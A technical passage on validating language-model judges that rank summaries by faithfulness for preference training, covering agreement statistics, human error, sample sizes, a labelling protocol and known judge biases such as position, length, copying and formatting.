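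A developer cannot infer how well a metric agrees with people on individual outputs from how well it agrees with them on whole systems, or vice versa. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that BLEU, a word-overlap metric, correlated above 0.9 with human judgments across systems translating into English, but below 0.5 on single segments. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) reports the reverse for MoverScore, an embedding metric, on a group of summarisers that copy sentences from the source. Its correlation with human judgments was only 0.05 across the systems, but 0.74 among summaries of the same document.

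Even the system-level correlation depends on how different the systems are. When Deutsch, Dror and Roth compared only systems with similar ROUGE scores, as researchers usually do in practice, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgments fell to nearly zero (*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, 2022). Candidates from one generator are likely to be similar too.

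### Counting pairs, with and without ties

The simplest measure of within-document agreement is pairwise accuracy, the share of same-document pairs that the judge orders as people do. Kendall's tau uses the same counts but runs from −1 to 1. With R pairs in the same order, W pairs in the opposite order and no ties,

τ = (R − W) / (R + W) = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 75% is therefore a tau of 0.5.

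Ties make agreement harder to measure. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that experts gave equal scores to 53% of English–German translation pairs, mostly because neither translation had an error. Let H be the number of pairs that only the readers tie, J the number that only the judge ties, T the number that both tie, and N the total number of pairs. The flood-wall candidates show how the choice of formula matters. Suppose readers call A and B equally faithful, and C and D equally unfaithful. The entailment judge from the earlier example ordered all six pairs, so R = 4 and H = 2. The claim-splitting judge tied A with B and C with D, so R = 4 and T = 2.

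| Statistic | Formula | Entailment judge | Claim judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without ties | R / (R + W) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau-a | (R − W) / N | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau-b | (R − W) / √((R + W + H)(R + W + J)) | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with ties | (R + T) / N | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The first two formulas give the judges the same score, though one judge shows two preferences that people do not have. Tau-b does better, but it is undefined whenever people or the judge give every candidate for a document the same score. Researchers usually drop such documents, which can favour a metric that ties the difficult ones. In the translation data, MaTESe, a metric that produces many ties, had a higher tau-b than a competitor (0.281 against 0.270). On the documents where MaTESe's tau-b was defined, however, the competitor's was higher (0.296 against 0.281). Deutsch, Foster and Freitag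 therefore recommend accuracy with ties, which uses every document.

For preference training, another useful measure is R / (R + W + H), the fraction of the judge's stated preferences that people share. It is 0.67 for the entailment judge and 1.00 for the claim judge. Any other stated preferences would add label noise to the training data, either because they reverse people's preferences (W) or because people see no difference (H).

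For judges with decimal scores, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag add a step called tie calibration. It treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on labelled pairs. For the entailment judge, any threshold between 0.22 and 0.33 would tie A with B and C with D, raising accuracy to 1.00. Thresholds don't always transfer to new data. One chosen on Chinese–English translations from 2021, when 23% of pairs were tied, worked poorly on those from 2022, when 41% were. A developer should choose the threshold on one set of documents and report accuracy on another.

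Counting pairs also gives a trivial difference the same weight as a serious one. Dilanni and Deutsch instead take the difference between the two scores in each pair of outputs from the same source, and correlate the judge's differences with the human ones. When they treated new rounds of human annotation as metrics, their statistic ranked those rounds first and second for English–German, while accuracy with ties ranked them fifth and eighth. However, a single extreme score can distort their statistic, so it is best reported alongside accuracy.

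### Correcting for chance

Accuracy with ties needs a baseline. In the English–German data, a useless metric that called every pair a tie had an accuracy of 53.4%, while the best real metric reached 60.5%. Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure of agreement, makes this kind of adjustment:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and annotator chose labels independently, each using every label as often as they actually did. Suppose both call 60% of pairs a tie and prefer each position in 20%. Expected agreement is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, so an observed agreement of 72% gives a kappa of 0.50. If there are no ties and both positions are preferred equally often, expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa equals Kendall's tau.

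Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is much more common than the other, because of how it estimates chance agreement. Suppose the judge and the annotator each label 95% of summaries faithful and agree on 92% of them. Kappa is only 0.16, because labeling at random at those rates would produce 90.5% agreement. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.91 for the same labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports AC1 and raw agreement instead of kappa for this reason. But AC1 also depends on how common each label is. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), which had language models read company filings, changing which documents counted raised kappa and lowered AC1 for all six pairs of systems.

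Pairwise labels mostly avoid this problem if the developer randomises which candidate comes first. Without randomisation, they can make it worse. If the better candidate is always first, kappa is 0 for any judge that makes at least one mistake. In RewardBench, a benchmark of better and worse answers, the better answer had always come first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, randomised the order and found kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

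The same paper shows why raw agreement and kappa should be calculated on the same pairs. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the best judge had a raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, but with three equally common labels, correcting for chance would lower 85% only to about 0.77. Their raw figure excludes pairs that people rated as ties, which probably explains much of the remaining difference.

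### The limit set by human error

People also make mistakes, and these lower the agreement that even a good judge can reach. Suppose a judge and an annotator each order 85% of pairs correctly, with independent errors and no ties. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

If a judge and an annotator are each right on 85% of pairs, they agree on 74.5%. Even a perfect judge would agree with that annotator on only 85%. If a is the judge's accuracy and h the annotator's, their agreement is ah + (1 − a)(1 − h), so a developer who knows h can solve for a. The developer can estimate h from how often two equally accurate annotators agree. If they agree on 74.5% of pairs, each is right on about 85%.

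A majority vote of several annotators is a better standard than one annotator's judgment. The majority of three independent annotators, each 85% accurate, is right 93.9% of the time, and the same judge agrees with that majority on 80.7% of pairs. The judge is no more accurate than before, but someone comparing this 80.7% with the 74.5% agreement between individual annotators could wrongly conclude that the judge outperforms them.

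*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by holding out each annotator in turn and comparing that person with the pooled rating of the others. The paper re-examines three software-engineering benchmarks, on tasks such as summarising code. The best judge from each original study scored below the held-out humans overall. Judges sometimes seemed to beat people on the most disputed items, but this can result from selecting items on which annotators' ratings diverge, since that divergence makes each annotator look worse. On disputed code summaries, a human put in the judge's place showed a similar advantage.

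Formal tests build on the same comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test in which at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge matches the others at least as well as that person did, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it does so for at least half the annotators. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to data in which different people label different items. It repeatedly swaps one human label per item for the judge's and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several annotators. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. About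 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset.

Passing the test shows that a judge can stand in for a typical annotator, so the test is easier to pass when the annotators are careless. A correlation threshold is no more reliable. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those 36 also had a kappa within or above the human range.

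None of these methods detects errors that the judge and the annotators share. If both get the same 15% of pairs wrong, they agree on every pair, but the judge is right only 85% of the time. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* points out that nobody can tell a shared error from a correct answer by the labels alone. It is therefore worth rechecking a sample of the pairs on which everyone agreed against the source.

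The choice of annotators can matter more than their number. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. For factual consistency, one judge's scores had a correlation of 0.605 with the experts' average rating and 0.025 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.63 with the average of the other four, so they were not answering at random. But their ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, which made them of little use for ranking candidate summaries. High agreement among annotators therefore does not prove that they are measuring faithfulness.

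Low agreement can come from inconsistent annotators or from candidates that barely differ, not only from a bad judge. In *PrefScore*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) found that their summary metric's within-document correlation with human scores was 0.38 for systems that write new sentences and 0.11 for systems that copy sentences from the source. Every other metric they tested also did worse on the copied summaries, and they cite the dataset's creators, who attribute this to low agreement among the annotators. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), a study of matching records across databases, found that three judges had correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with human scores overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among true matches, which people had all scored high. The study warns that such a narrow spread of scores lowers a rank correlation by itself.

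### How many pairs to label

An accuracy measured on a sample has a margin of error. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, the 95% margin is approximately 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). With an accuracy of 75% on 200 pairs,

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.06

so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 69% to 81%. Halving the margin to 3 points takes 800 pairs.

Pairs from the same document are not independent, because a document that is hard for the judge may cause errors on several of them. The usual correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per document and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Four candidates per document form six pairs, so 33 documents would supply about 200 pairs. If ρ is 0.2, these count as about 100 independent pairs, and the margin of error grows to 8.5 points. Taking one pair from each of 200 documents avoids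 this loss, but annotators then have more documents to read.

When several pairs come from one document, a bootstrap by document gives a suitable margin of error. A program draws documents at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each document together, and recalculates the accuracy. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Landesberg and Narayanan both group their data this way, by prompt and by article.

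To compare two judges, a developer should run them on the same pairs and look at the ones where only one judge is right. Suppose the first judge is right on 150 of 200 pairs and the second on 158, including 11 pairs that only the first gets right and 19 that only the second gets right. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the sample does not show which judge is better.

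### A validation protocol

The pairs should come from the generator the developer plans to train, at the sampling settings planned for training. Adding obviously bad outputs makes any judge look better. When Landesberg included deliberately unhelpful answers, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and agreement on pairs without ties rose from 68% to 88%, though the judge was no better at the original comparisons. In a small pilot where all four answers to each of 24 prompts came from a single generator, the pooled correlation was 0.70, but the judge picked the best answer only 27% of the time, when chance would give 25%.

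About 400 documents with one pair each is a reasonable sample size. Random pairs may include few with large score gaps, so the developer can sample more of those, as long as the overall accuracy weights each gap size by how often it occurs among random pairs.

Annotators should see the source and both candidates in random order, without the judge's scores. The question should cover faithfulness alone, such as "Which summary makes more serious claims that the source does not support?" If the question is broader, people may reward fluency or detail. In SummEval, ratings of different qualities were correlated, more strongly among crowdworkers (0.54 on average) than among experts (0.44).

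Annotators comparing two summaries should be able to answer "first", "second" or "equal". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) explains that a forced choice loses information when an annotator finds more than one answer reasonable. A separate "cannot tell" option is also useful because it distinguishes pairs the annotator could not check from pairs that are equally faithful.

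At least three people should label each pair, after practising on examples with agreed answers. They should work independently at first, and the developer should keep every individual label. Agreement among SummEval's experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's scores. Discussion may well produce better final labels, but only the independent round shows how much people disagree.

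The judge should then run with the same model version, prompt and settings that will label the training data. If it compares candidates directly, it should see each pair in both orders. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen 3 8B, almost always repeated its verdicts (a reliability of 0.992) but strongly favoured one position.

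Finally, the developer should report accuracy by the size of the judge's score gap, along with the human ties, the margin of error and the held-out-human baseline. These invented results for 400 pairs show the format:

| Judge's score gap | Pairs | Same order as people | People tie | Opposite order | Accuracy without human ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 120 | 36 | 54 | 30 | 55% |
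| 0.05 to 0.20 | 100 | 48 | 32 | 20 | 71% |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 100 | 67 | 20 | 13 | 84% |
| Over 0.50 | 80 | 68 | 8 | 4 | 94% |
| All pairs | 400 | 219 | 114 | 67 | 77% |

The overall accuracy of 77% does not describe any of the rows well. Below a gap of 0.05, the judge's preferences can't be distinguished from guesses, because the margin of error on the 66 pairs that people ordered is about 12 points. Above 0.50, people reversed only 4 of the judge's 80 preferences. The judge's gap is the right one to use because it is available for every training pair, while the human gap is known only for the labelled sample.

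## When the rankings match human judgement and when they do not

Whether an automatic ranking matches human judgement depends largely on the pair of candidates. Agreement is usually good when one candidate is clearly worse. It falls when the two are similarly faithful, when an error reuses the source's own words, or when the candidates differ in style. If the judge compares candidates side by side, the order in which they are presented can also change the verdict.

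### A summariser trained on GPT-4's rankings

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, trained a summarizer on a language model's rankings and then had human readers judge its summaries. They started with BART, which has about 350 million parameters, and trained it to imitate roughly 10,000 news summaries by GPT-3.5. They then continued training in two ways, for similar API fees. One version of BART imitated GPT-4's summaries. The other used contrastive learning, through the BRIO method with GPT-4's rankings in place of ROUGE scores. BART wrote eight candidate summaries for each article, and GPT-4 ranked them using the GPTRank prompt.

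Liu and colleagues acted as the expert annotators themselves and compared the two versions' summaries of 50 test articles, with each pair in random order. The ranking-trained version won 33 comparisons, the imitation-trained version won 11, and 6 were ties. Counting each tie as a win for both gives totals of 39 and 17. Length can't explain the result, because the summaries' average lengths differed by only about 1%.

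However, GPT-4 agreed only weakly with the experts. Liu and colleagues had it compare summaries from the two BART versions with summaries from GPT-3.5, and its agreement with the experts' majority vote was 0.105, where 0 is roughly chance. A majority vote of crowdworkers reached 0.166, and individual crowdworkers 0.062. GPT-4 also reversed 51% of its verdicts when the two summaries swapped places. The other automatic judges did worse. G-Eval with GPT-4 had an agreement of −0.019, probably because it often gave different summaries the same score.

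Such a judge could still improve a summariser, probably because the training pairs were easier to rank. The agreement figures come from systems of similar quality. For training, however, Liu and colleagues generated 32 candidates per article and kept the eight least alike, which makes clear differences more common. Eight candidates also form 28 pairs, and random errors partly cancel out over that many comparisons.

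We can learn little about faithfulness from the experiment, because Liu and colleagues left it out of their human evaluation. They had seen few factual errors in the summaries and judged that studying such errors would take a much larger sample. The human judgements were also an unstable standard, since the experts agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Given two nearly identical summaries of an opinion poll, one expert preferred the more concise summary, while the other two liked how the longer one drew attention to the poll. The model judges were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the 51% reversal rate does not describe current models.

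### How far apart the candidates are

Judges are least reliable on close pairs, where the two outputs are similar in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that two problems researchers usually study separately, judges contradicting themselves and judges disagreeing with people, both depend on the size of this quality gap. It adds that close pairs matter least for ranking whole systems. They matter more in preference training, where every close pair left in the data becomes a label.

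A judge's low confidence is a useful sign that a pair is close. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran twelve bias tests on eight decision models (judges that return only probabilities) and seven large language models. Most tests changed something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers. In most tests, the change reversed 30% of the verdicts that the decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. In the two exceptions, an emotional tone, or an invented citation on the better answer, could reverse even confident verdicts.

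Similarity between two candidates is a much weaker sign of an unreliable verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compare the results. Pairs on which a judge's verdict depended on the order in which the summaries were shown had an average embedding similarity of 0.876, against 0.868 for the others. Similarity is especially misleading for faithfulness. Flood-wall candidates B and C differ by one digit, yet only B is faithful. A developer should therefore filter pairs by the judge's score gap, checked against human labels, and keep similar pairs if the gap is large.

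### The kind of error

Some errors are hard to detect because every word in them comes from the source. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) ran a re-ranking experiment that Laban and colleagues later cited as a warning about entailment models. A summariser generated five candidate summaries for each of 200 news articles, and crowdworkers checked every sentence against the article. For 107 articles, the candidates included at least one correct and one incorrect summary. Falke and colleagues re-ranked the candidates for those articles with five entailment models, using the same scoring rule as the simpler version of SummaC.

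| Ranking method | Articles with an incorrect summary in first place |
|---|---|
| Summariser's original order | 42.1% |
| Random order | 50.7% |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder | 45.8% |
| ESIM | 39.3% |
| InferSent | 38.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% |

BERT, the strongest of the five on standard entailment tests, corrected the first choice for 25 articles and made it incorrect for 10. On a separate sample of 100 articles, Falke and colleagues used ESIM to re-rank 100 candidates for each article, and the share of incorrect first choices rose from 26% to 29%. That increase of three articles could be chance.

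They also built 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, that covered the same content. The models failed to put the correct sentence first in 32% to 43% of pairs. People got 16% wrong, so even a careful human ranking would contain some errors. In one example, the source reports that a home built for a former prime minister had opened for inspection, but the incorrect summary says the home was built for inspection. All five models gave this summary an entailment probability of at least 96%, probably because nearly all its words appear in the source.

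Newer judges do better, but still depend partly on surface features. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier to predict human faithfulness labels from features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six judges they tested, including MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini, did worse on the hard summaries, and QuestEval and SummaC did much worse. Mistakes in the labels may explain part of this drop. If an annotator wrongly marked a faithful copy as unfaithful, the classifier would confidently disagree, so the summary would count as hard and an accurate judge would be marked wrong.

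A second test by Ramprasad and Wallace avoids this problem. They took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits, and compared how much each correction changed the score with how much harmless rewording did. QuestEval's scores hardly changed after the corrections. SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore were especially sensitive to rewording, and some judges' scores changed more after rewording than after a real correction. GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable and consistently scored the corrected summaries higher.

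Large language models have a different weakness. They may judge a summary against what they learned in training rather than against the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini encyclopedia articles altered to support a false claim. It scored the true but unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake on unaltered articles. The rate is low, but the error would be systematic in a dataset full of fiction, outdated documents or surprising news. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. Language-model judges occasionally rewarded fluent but poorly supported claims that human raters marked down, particularly claims about rarely mentioned people and things.

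### How much the output copies

Summaries that copy more of the source text are often more faithful. When Falke and colleagues checked 100 summaries from each of three systems, they found errors in 8% of the summaries from the system that copied most, and in 25% and 26% of those from the two that reworded more. A judge can therefore look accurate by rewarding copied text, but it will fail when a faithful summary uses new wording or when one word in the copied text has been changed.

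*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) found that the scores of two entailment-based judges, FactCC and DAE, correlated more strongly with copying than with human ratings of faithfulness. It measured copying by density, roughly the average length of the passages that a summary takes word for word from its source. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with density and 0.36 with human ratings, while DAE's had correlations of 0.76 and 0.38.

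Durmus and colleagues then checked how often each measure ranked two summarisation systems in the right order, both across all 16 systems in their data and within a group that people rated as highly faithful and that copied relatively little.

| Measure | Correct order, all systems | Correct order, faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
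| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC rebuilt on Electra, a newer model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| Judge trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Within the second group, the existing judges did worse than guessing. For the last row of the table, Durmus and colleagues used adversarial training. They added a component trained to predict density from the judge's internal representation, and trained the judge to make that prediction fail. The resulting accuracy of 59% was roughly double that of an ordinary Electra judge, but still not much better than chance.

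These figures are averages over whole systems, and the judges are several years old, so the percentages won't apply to a modern judge ranking candidates for one document. The pattern is still worth checking for, because modern language models reword heavily and their candidates probably resemble the difficult group more than the easy one. A developer can calculate the density of both candidates in each labelled pair and see whether the judge ranks the one with more copying higher in cases where people do not. If it does, training on its rankings may teach the generator to copy.

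### Length and style

Longer summaries often win when a judge compares overall quality. In an experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and winners were about 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then had the models revise each summary until it was close to 10% of the article's length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, although the average difference was only about one word.

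Some of that preference may be reasonable, because a longer summary usually contains more information. Lukassen and colleagues removed this advantage by padding answers with words that add nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but all five 2026 language models they tested penalised it. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that length was not linked to the preferences of either people or GPT-3.5 when they judged answers to general instructions. The size and direction of a length effect therefore depend on the judge and on what the extra words contain.

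Extra text can distort scores even when judges rate only faithfulness. Ramprasad and Wallace added random sentences from the source to unfaithful summaries without correcting the errors. Most judges then scored the summaries higher, often by as much as for a real correction. A developer can limit this by ranking candidates of similar length, or by using a judge that lowers the whole summary's score for any unsupported claim.

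Formatting and tone also affect automatic rankings. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with and without markdown, a simple code for headings, bullets and bold type. People chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking the judges to reason before answering reduced this preference but did not remove it. Tone had a larger effect on the decision models tested by Lukassen and colleagues. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. However, a language model had rewritten those answers and may have made them less clear as well as more emotional. Summaries from one generator usually share a format and tone, so these effects should be smaller when comparing them than when comparing the output of different systems.

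### Domain and source length

A judge's performance on one kind of text only weakly predicts its performance on another. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks, 11 moved by at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top three on all of them. Those benchmarks mostly cover general answer quality, but AlignScore's performance at judging faithfulness also varies across datasets. Falke and colleagues suspected that their entailment models did poorly partly because news differed from the text the models were trained on.

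*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language-model judges were less capable on summaries of whole books, and that they recognised faithful statements much better than unfaithful ones. The second finding is no longer true of every judge, because gpt-6-sol recognised unfaithful statements better than faithful ones in the RAGTruth test described earlier. But RAGTruth doesn't contain books, so it can't show whether judges have also improved on very long documents.

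### The order of presentation

The order of the summaries affects only judges that see them together, not entailment models that score each one separately. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 chose the second summary in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Zarei and colleagues found that the direction of this bias depends on whether the prompt puts the article before or after the two summaries. They counted how often swapping the summaries reversed the verdict when ties were not allowed.

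| Judge | Reversals with the article first | Reversals with the summaries first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 32.7% |

In seven of these eight combinations, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Zarei and colleagues think that position decides the verdict when the judge finds little else to separate the candidates. This fits their results by criterion. After they applied the remedies described below, verdicts still changed with order in 42.7% of informativeness comparisons but in only 15.3% of comparisons on consistency, the criterion closest to faithfulness.

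The size of the bias varies greatly between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, when shown pairs of SummEval news summaries in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs and whichever came first for only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices departed from an even split between the two positions by 0.2 percentage points, while those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash departed by 12.5 points, so the bias can differ widely even within a model family.

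The method of reading the verdict can also inflate the bias. Some evaluation software takes the judge's answer from its first-token probabilities, without letting it write anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied 924 pairs on which the judge did not begin with a verdict. The reversal rate on these pairs was 89.7% when the verdict was read from the first token and 47.5% when it was read from the finished answer. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so a developer who checks only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

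A developer can test for order effects without human labels by running each comparison in both orders. That is a major saving. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that repeating its own consistency checks with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days for a single dataset. There are several ways to use the two verdicts:

- Keep only the pairs on which both verdicts agree. In *Judging the Judges*, this kind of swap lowered measured accuracy by 4 to 13 points on a benchmark where one answer is clearly better, because it threw away correct verdicts. In preference training, a discarded pair costs money but adds no wrong label.
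- Average the judge's probabilities from both orders. For the decision models tested by Lukassen and colleagues, this removed the position bias by construction and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.
- Let the judge answer "equal", and have it write an analysis of each summary first. Zarei and colleagues found that this combination reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Offering "equal" without the written analysis often made disagreement worse.

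The combined remedy leaves far fewer usable pairs. Across the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge picked the same winner in both orders in 9% to 29% of comparisons, and rated the pair equal both times in 51% to 67%. Zarei and colleagues collected no human labels, so it is unknown whether the remaining preferences are more accurate or only more consistent.

### Scores and direct comparisons

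Scoring each candidate separately avoids order effects, but it can produce a different ranking from pairwise comparison. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate answers to general instructions from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs. They converted the ratings into preferences and checked these against the direct comparisons for 42,000 pairs. People did both tasks for 500 pairs. The two methods gave conflicting results in 58% to 59% of cases for both people and GPT-3.5.

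| Result of rating and comparing | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer preferred | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Equal under both methods | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Equal under one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% | 8.9% |

In most of the conflicts, therefore, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. When both produced a preference, they still contradicted each other 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Correcting the overall agreement for chance gives a kappa of only about 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5.

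The human figure overstates the effect of the method, because different people gave the ratings and made the comparisons. For GPT-3.5, Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever swapping the answers changed the verdict, which adds to the mismatches. Conflicts were more common on close pairs. The two answers' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when people's ratings and comparisons agreed on a winner, and by 1.28 when they conflicted.

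Individual ratings and direct comparisons disagree partly because they draw attention to different things. Bansal and colleagues report that people gave higher ratings to denser answers but favoured accuracy when comparing two answers directly. These people were asked about overall quality. Asking only about unsupported claims leaves less room for such shifts, so the two methods may disagree less about faithfulness, though the experiments did not test this.

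The measured improvement also depends on whether evaluators rate answers or compare them. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained scorer raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained scorer and 5 for the rating-trained one. A developer who trains on comparisons and tests only with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement. It is safer to test with both methods, using at least a small sample of human judgements.

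### When judge and generator are related

Language models may favour their own writing. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier research that found this, but Zarei and colleagues saw no overall sign of it when GPT-OSS-120b judged its own summaries and those of three other models. Liu and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-3.5, which preferred the summaries of both ranking-trained BART versions to its own. One version was trained on GPT-3.5's rankings and the other on GPT-4's.

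Self-preference is a smaller problem for ranking candidates than for comparing systems. If all the candidates come from one generator, a judge that favours that generator's style should raise all their scores by a similar amount. The problem returns when a pair mixes two sources, such as a generator's own summary and a stronger model's. It also returns at the final check if a judge compares the trained generator with its rivals. The self-exclusion rule in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* avoids this.

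Shared mistakes are harder to avoid. If the generator and the judge have learned the same false fact, the generator is likely to write it and the judge is likely to accept it. Using a judge from another company gives only limited protection. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how easily each prompt could reverse a verdict, once for the decision models and once for the 2026 language models, which came from several companies. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.95. Some of the reversals may have been reasonable, because a few edits probably changed the quality of an answer. But agreement from a second judge is still weaker evidence than it looks, and a developer needs a sample of answers checked by people to detect shared errors.

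### What stronger judges have fixed

Position bias has fallen the most. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for each of the five language models from 2026. For the two judges from 2024, it changed 37 in 100 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 21 in 100 (GPT-4o). The newer models also no longer reward padding, but they sometimes overcorrect and reject a better answer because it contains padding. The effects of emotional tone and invented citations have not weakened.

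Cheaper judges are still less reliable. All eight decision models had a position bias, which affected up to 24% of a model's verdicts. Two were also much more easily swayed than Qwen3.8-27B, the language model they are built on. A note claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts, compared with 6% of Qwen's. A developer who picks a decision model for its price should therefore average its verdicts over both answer orders and keep such notes out of the prompt.

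The low reversal rates for 2026 models come from pairs in which one answer was usually better. Zarei and colleagues found far more reversals with nearly equivalent summaries, but they tested older or smaller models and ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning, so it is unclear how well the newest models would do on such close pairs. On faithfulness itself, judges have most clearly improved at recognising real corrections despite changes in wording. GPT-4o-mini was already much more dependable at this than the older specialised judges.

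### Conditions and what to do about them

| Condition | What to expect | Strength of the evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large quality difference | Good agreement with people | Strong for general quality, moderate for faithfulness | Prefer these pairs for training |
| Small quality difference | Unstable verdicts, and people disagree too | Strong, from several kinds of test | Allow ties and set a minimum score gap |
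| Error that reuses the source's words | Older entailment models often miss it | Strong for older models, limited for new ones | Use a judge that reads the whole source, and include such errors in the labelled sample |
| Source that contradicts common knowledge | A language model may side with its own knowledge | Moderate, from one direct test of one model | Tell the judge to use only the source, and test it on altered documents |
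| Different amounts of copying | Some judges favour the candidate that copies more | Strong for judges from 2020 and 2021, weaker for current ones | Compare the density of preferred and rejected candidates |
| Different lengths | The effect varies in size and direction | Strong that it exists, mixed on direction | Match candidate lengths and report agreement by length difference |
| Different formatting or tone | Large effects on some judges, even confident ones | Moderate, and mostly about general quality | Use one format and tone for all candidates |
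| New domain or very long source | Published accuracy may not carry over | Moderate for domain, weak for length | Label a sample from the real documents |
| Side-by-side comparison | Order matters most on close pairs and for small or cheap judges | Strong | Run both orders, then average them or keep consistent verdicts |
| Scores instead of comparisons | Many different preferences, mostly through ties | Moderate, from 2023 and about general quality | Test both methods against the same human labels |
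| Related judge and generator | Mixed evidence of self-preference, and a risk of shared errors | Weak for self-preference, moderate for shared errors | Check the result with an unrelated judge and a human sample |

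## Building and filtering the preference pairs

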